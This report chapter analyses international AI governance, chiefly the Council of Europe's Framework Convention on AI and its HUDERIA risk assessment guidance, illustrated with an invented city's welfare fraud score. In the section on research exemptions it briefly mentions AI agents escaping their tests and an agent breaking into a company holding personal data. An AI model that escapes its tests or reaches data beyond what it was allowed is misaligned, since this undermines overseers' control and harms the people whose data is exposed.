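The strongest argument for these broad texts is that governments accept them. Very few countries could write a complete AI policy from scratch, and the OECD and UNESCO have given governments a common vocabulary and a list of things to check, so officials in Cambodia and Chile, for example, can compare their assessments. Later guidance can also make broad wording more precise, as the due diligence guidance did for the OECD's principle of accountability. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, also argues that shared principles help national rules work together.

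Critics can answer that governments agree so readily because the texts leave the hard questions open. The ITU observes that terms such as "fairness" and "accountability" in UNESCO's Recommendation are open to interpretation in each context. Governments also reached agreement by leaving out military AI, which neither the 2024 resolution nor the Global Digital Compact covers. But Guterres told the Security Council in November that algorithms reportedly have a growing influence on life-and-death decisions in war.

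The critics are right about the OECD's principles, but UNESCO's text shows that broad agreement doesn't always require vagueness. UNESCO's 193 members accepted a text that puts human rights above other considerations and opposes mass surveillance. The United States wasn't a member when they accepted it, but China and Saudi Arabia both signed. Saudi Arabia had abstained on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and it hosted UNESCO's latest forum on AI ethics in September.

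A government loses little by accepting a strict rule that nobody can enforce. No state had to dismantle a camera network to sign UNESCO's text, and fewer would probably have signed if a court could have ordered them to dismantle one. So wide agreement seems to depend on weak enforcement at least as much as on vague wording. *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) reports that UNESCO's deputy director-general, Asa Regner, admitted at the forum that governance "struggles to keep pace" with AI.

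A binding version would also leave some conflicts unresolved. Giving rights precedence settles a conflict between a right and administrative convenience, but not one between two rights. To check for discrimination, the invented city would still need to know who belongs to the minority, which sets privacy against equal treatment, and both are human rights. UNESCO's members left such cases to assessment in context, so someone in each country still has to decide them.

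A wrongly flagged claimant can cite UNESCO's Recommendation to the city, and a sympathetic judge might use it to interpret the law. But she can make the city restore her payments only under a statute or treaty that binds it.

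## The Council of Europe treaty and its link to the EU AI Act

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI could help her, but it isn't yet in force. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted the treaty in May 2024. Wahl (2025), in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, calls it the first legally binding international instrument on AI. It is also the most explicit combination of the three frameworks, with human rights as its aim, principles as general duties for governments, and risk management as its method.

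The Council of Europe's member states negotiated the treaty with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Japan and Peru. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) says that governments need some flexibility in carrying out the treaty because their legal systems and traditions differ.

### Rights, principles and risk in one text

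The Council of Europe (2024) opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Each party, meaning the EU or a state that has ratified the treaty, must apply the human rights it already recognises to AI systems, from design to retirement. The treaty creates no new human rights, and it divides the task of applying existing ones among several chapters.

| Part of the treaty | What a party must do | Framework |
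|---|---|---|
| General obligations | Keep AI consistent with human rights, and protect democratic processes and the courts | Rights |
| Principles | Give effect to dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation | Principles |
| Remedies and safeguards | Give people information, a way to complain and an effective remedy | Rights |
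| Risk and impact management | Have risks identified, assessed, reduced and recorded, and consider bans | Risk |
| Implementation and follow-up | Consult the public, set up independent oversight and report to the other parties | All of them |

The general obligations cover some harms that have no individual victim. Parties must seek to protect people's ability to form opinions freely. A government would therefore have reason to act on a popular chatbot that favours one political party, even if no voter could show that it had wronged her.

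The treaty requires governments to act on principles such as transparency, whereas an ethics code gives that duty to nobody in particular. The drafters deliberately kept the principles very general so that governments could apply them as circumstances change. The duties also vary in strength. A party must have measures to ensure adequate transparency, but it only has to promote the reliability of AI systems "as appropriate". Someone in each country must then work out what each principle requires, as British financial firms once did with their regulator's principles.

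The chapter on remedies would matter most to a wrongly flagged claimant in the invented city. Her government would have to ensure that someone documents the score, that the information is enough for her to contest the decision, and that she can complain to an authority. Where relevant, the information should also let her contest the use of the score itself, which goes further than the AI Act's right to an explanation. But a party to the treaty has to provide remedies only to the extent that its international obligations already require them, and it has to inform affected people only "where appropriate and applicable".

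Article 16, on risk, requires measures that account for the severity and probability of harm. They must include monitoring and documentation throughout a system's life. Where appropriate, they should also include testing before first use and consider the views of the people whose rights are at stake. Each government must assess whether it needs to ban uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

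A risk grade under the treaty affects how much work a government demands, but not what people are entitled to, because under Article 21 nothing in the treaty limits existing human rights. If the invented city's score carried a low risk of discrimination, the government could ask for fewer tests, but it couldn't excuse an actual case of discrimination on the grounds that such cases were rare. The OECD's principles don't put rights ahead of risk in this way.

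Governments have a lot of freedom in how they carry out the treaty. They may "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state whose laws already do enough can ratify without passing a new one. Guidance and court rulings can also count as measures. Every party must have at least one independent body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance. Each party reports to a conference of the parties within two years, and the conference can make recommendations. Governments settle disputes with each other by negotiation or other peaceful means, and the treaty creates no court that could hear a claimant's case.

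### HUDERIA, step by step

Article 16 doesn't explain how to assess a system, so the Council of Europe has published guidance called HUDERIA (from "human rights, democracy and the rule of law"). Britain's Alan Turing Institute prepared the original proposal. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) has four elements: context analysis, stakeholder engagement, risk and impact assessment, and a mitigation plan. It mentions AI that detects wrongly paid benefits as a use where mistakes can be severe and often affect vulnerable people.

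Suppose the invented city plans to stop payments on the day its fraud score flags someone, and works through HUDERIA before buying the score. In the context analysis, a team of technical and non-technical experts describes the system and the people it could affect. The team then looks for risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely. It would find that many claimants are poor, that records of past investigations may reflect old prejudices, and that the score relies on postcodes.

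The team uses these findings to decide how much further work the system needs. It can end the process if the likely impacts are insignificant, or abandon the system if its use would be incompatible with human rights. It also considers "zero questions", such as whether existing methods would solve the problem better and whether the system would affect different groups equitably. The invented city would therefore compare its score with hiring more caseworkers, as it would under UNESCO's Recommendation.

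The zero questions are meant to show whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks. Yeung and Bygrave see rights as boundaries, so they would object to asking this about a system that clearly violates them. HUDERIA largely meets their objection by treating incompatibility with human rights as a separate reason to reject a system.

During stakeholder engagement, the team identifies the people who are most at risk and have the least influence over the system. Its members consider what their own backgrounds might lead them to miss, then decide why and how to consult others. If nobody on the invented city's team has lived on benefits, they may not realise that a family can lose its home after a three-week gap in payments. Claimants could tell them, but HUDERIA lets the city decide whether to consult anyone.

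The risk and impact assessment examines each harm in more detail. HUDERIA divides severity into three parts, as the UN's Guiding Principles on business do. Scale is how serious the harm is, scope is how many people it affects and for how long, and reversibility is how far those people can return to their earlier situation. The team estimates probability separately. For the invented city, the team might produce the following table, which again assumes that one in 500 flagged people loses their home.

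| Harm to honest claimants in the invented city | Scale | Scope | Reversibility | Probability in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful investigation | Moderate | 3,500 people, for weeks | Mostly reversible | 3.6% |
| Stopped payments | Serious for anyone without savings | 3,500 people, for three weeks | The city can repay the money, but a missed rent payment may have lasting effects | 3.6% |
| Loss of a home | Very serious | About 7 people, perhaps for years | Hard to reverse | 0.007% |
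| Unequal treatment of the minority | Serious | 1,400 people wrongly flagged, every year | Hard to reverse if people stop trusting the city | 7.1%, against 2.7% for others |

The last row uses what HUDERIA calls a group's level of exposure, the proportion of its members that a system harms. A team looking only at the total of 3,500 could miss the gap between the minority and everyone else.

A team that ranked these harms by the number of people affected would put the lost homes last, while one that considered only severity might ignore the investigations. HUDERIA suggests considering both grave harms to a few people and lighter harms to many, which avoids the gaps in both expected risk and a severity-first approach. However, it lets each team choose between a calculation, a matrix and a qualitative judgement, so two teams could fill in the same table and still disagree about what to do.

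The judges in *Bridges* declined to count people in this way, but they were deciding one man's claim. The invented city's team is planning safeguards and needs to know how many people the safeguards would help.

The mitigation plan puts avoiding harm first, then reducing it, then restoring people to their earlier situation, and finally compensating them. The invented city could avoid most of the lost income by paying claimants during investigations, and reduce wrongful flags by dropping postcodes. If it still stopped somebody's payments by mistake, it could restore the payments and clear the rent arrears. Compensation would be for losses the city can't undo, such as a home that another family has since moved into. This order discourages the city from keeping a harmful system and just compensating the people it harms.

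The plan sets out who is responsible for each measure and how the team will monitor the results. The team repeats the assessment when the system or its surroundings change.

HUDERIA is voluntary, and users can choose which parts to use. The Council of Europe says that it has no legal effect and isn't an aid to interpreting the treaty. When the Council published the guidance in April 2026, detailed resources existed only for the context analysis. The invented city could learn more from HUDERIA than from the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27), but it could also skip the steps most likely to cause it trouble.

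### Companies, security, defence and research

The treaty fully covers public authorities and private firms acting on their behalf, including the invented city and a supplier that runs the fraud score under contract. For other private companies, each party to the treaty must address the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It declares either that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to these companies or that it will take "other appropriate measures". These can include voluntary measures, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report.

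The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors. Digital Watch reports that the Assembly saw weak coverage as a significant loophole, because private companies develop many AI systems. The Assembly urged member states to apply the whole treaty to companies, and hoped that reporting and peer pressure would bring progress over time. The drafters also expect governments that choose other measures to develop their approach as they regulate the private sector.

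Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that who was negotiating the treaty affected how it covers public authorities and private actors. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Assembly accepted that the drafters had to accommodate different legal and political traditions, which made the text general and abstract. The compromise may have attracted signatures, but hardly any signatories have ratified the treaty so far.

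The Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page kept by the Dutch government, contains three declarations on companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine will take other appropriate measures. The EU, like Norway, will apply the principles and obligations, but it will do so through the AI Act, and it adds that other EU law may contribute.

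Suppose a letting agency uses AI to choose tenants, and a woman suspects that it rejected her because of her ethnic origin. If the treaty were in force for Norway, the Norwegian government would have to ensure that she could get an effective remedy. Ukraine might try to meet its obligation with a voluntary code for letting agencies, provided it still honoured its existing human rights commitments.

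The EU's declaration is worded as strongly as Norway's, but it relies mainly on the AI Act, which would give the woman little help. Annex III doesn't list choosing tenants, so unless the program scores her credit, the agency probably has no high-risk duties and she has no right to an explanation under the Act. She would have to rely on data protection and discrimination law.

Other compromises limit what the treaty requires of governments. A party doesn't have to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still comply with international human rights law. The treaty does cover ordinary policing, so it would apply to the Metropolitan Police's cameras, but perhaps not to an intelligence agency that used the same software. It excludes matters of national defence entirely, as does the Council of Europe's founding statute.

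The Assembly had proposed narrowing the security exemption and allowing bans on some uses of AI. The signed treaty addresses both points, but each government decides which uses are bad enough to ban. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* praises the treaty's intent but says the treaty suffers from the usual exemptions needed to satisfy many nations.

Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This condition could matter for AI agents that escape from their tests, as OpenAI's did. An agent that breaks into a company holding personal data threatens the customers' privacy, so the exemption might not cover the developer's tests. The treaty is clearer on this point than the AI Act.

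### One ratification out of five

The treaty needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed.

The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 23 October, the Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and only one ratification, the EU's. No other ratification had been found by early December.

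The EU isn't a member state of the Council of Europe, so it doesn't count towards the three member states required. All 27 EU countries are members, but none has signed separately. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) describes the AI Act as fully harmonising the EU's rules, which probably helps explain why the EU joined as a single party. The three will therefore most likely come from the 15 other members that have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

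Some websites wrongly say that the treaty took effect on 1 November 2025. Werner (2024) updated *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* in August 2025 to say that Britain, France and Norway were among the countries that had ratified the treaty. None of them had, and France hasn't signed it. At the end of September 2025, Wahl still wrote that the treaty needed five ratifications to take effect.

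### What the treaty would add to the AI Act

If the invented city is in the EU, the treaty would change little in its supplier's daily work. The AI Act sets out how to manage risk much more precisely than the treaty does, and the treaty lets EU countries apply EU rules in their dealings with each other, as long as they respect the treaty's purpose. The treaty's main benefit would be making existing protections harder to remove. International agreements bind the EU's institutions, so legislators who wanted to abolish the right to an explanation would need to ensure that people could contest decisions in some other way.

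The treaty could also help people affected by systems outside the AI Act's high-risk tier. For example, if the supplier of the invented city's payslip program used the Act's filter to keep it out of that tier, a family that lost its benefits through a misread payslip would have no right to an explanation under the Act. The treaty's provisions on remedies depend on whether a system could significantly affect human rights, regardless of its tier under the Act, and a program that officials use to estimate a family's income could easily have that effect.

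If enough signatories ratified the treaty before the end of December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027, eight months before the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to listed uses. The EU would then have promised to apply the treaty to companies largely through duties that were not yet in effect. Until December 2027 it would have to rely on the parts of the Act already in force and on other laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation.

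The treaty would make more difference in countries without a law like the AI Act. Britain signed in September 2024 and still has no dedicated AI statute. If it ratified the treaty, ministers would have to show which law or other measure met each duty. They could cite equality and data protection law for many duties, but they would have to answer to other governments, as well as to Parliament, for the gaps the Joint Committee on Human Rights has found.

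Japan, whose AI Promotion Act contains no fines, signed the treaty in February 2025. If it ratifies, its government would need to ensure that anyone harmed by a public authority's AI could complain effectively and get enough information to do so. For private companies, it could choose other appropriate measures and still rely mostly on its voluntary guidelines.

The United States signed the treaty under President Biden, but the Trump administration's hostility to international control of AI makes ratification unlikely. If the United States never ratifies, the treaty won't bind the government best placed to regulate OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Countries that do ratify could still regulate what those companies sell there, as the EU already does.
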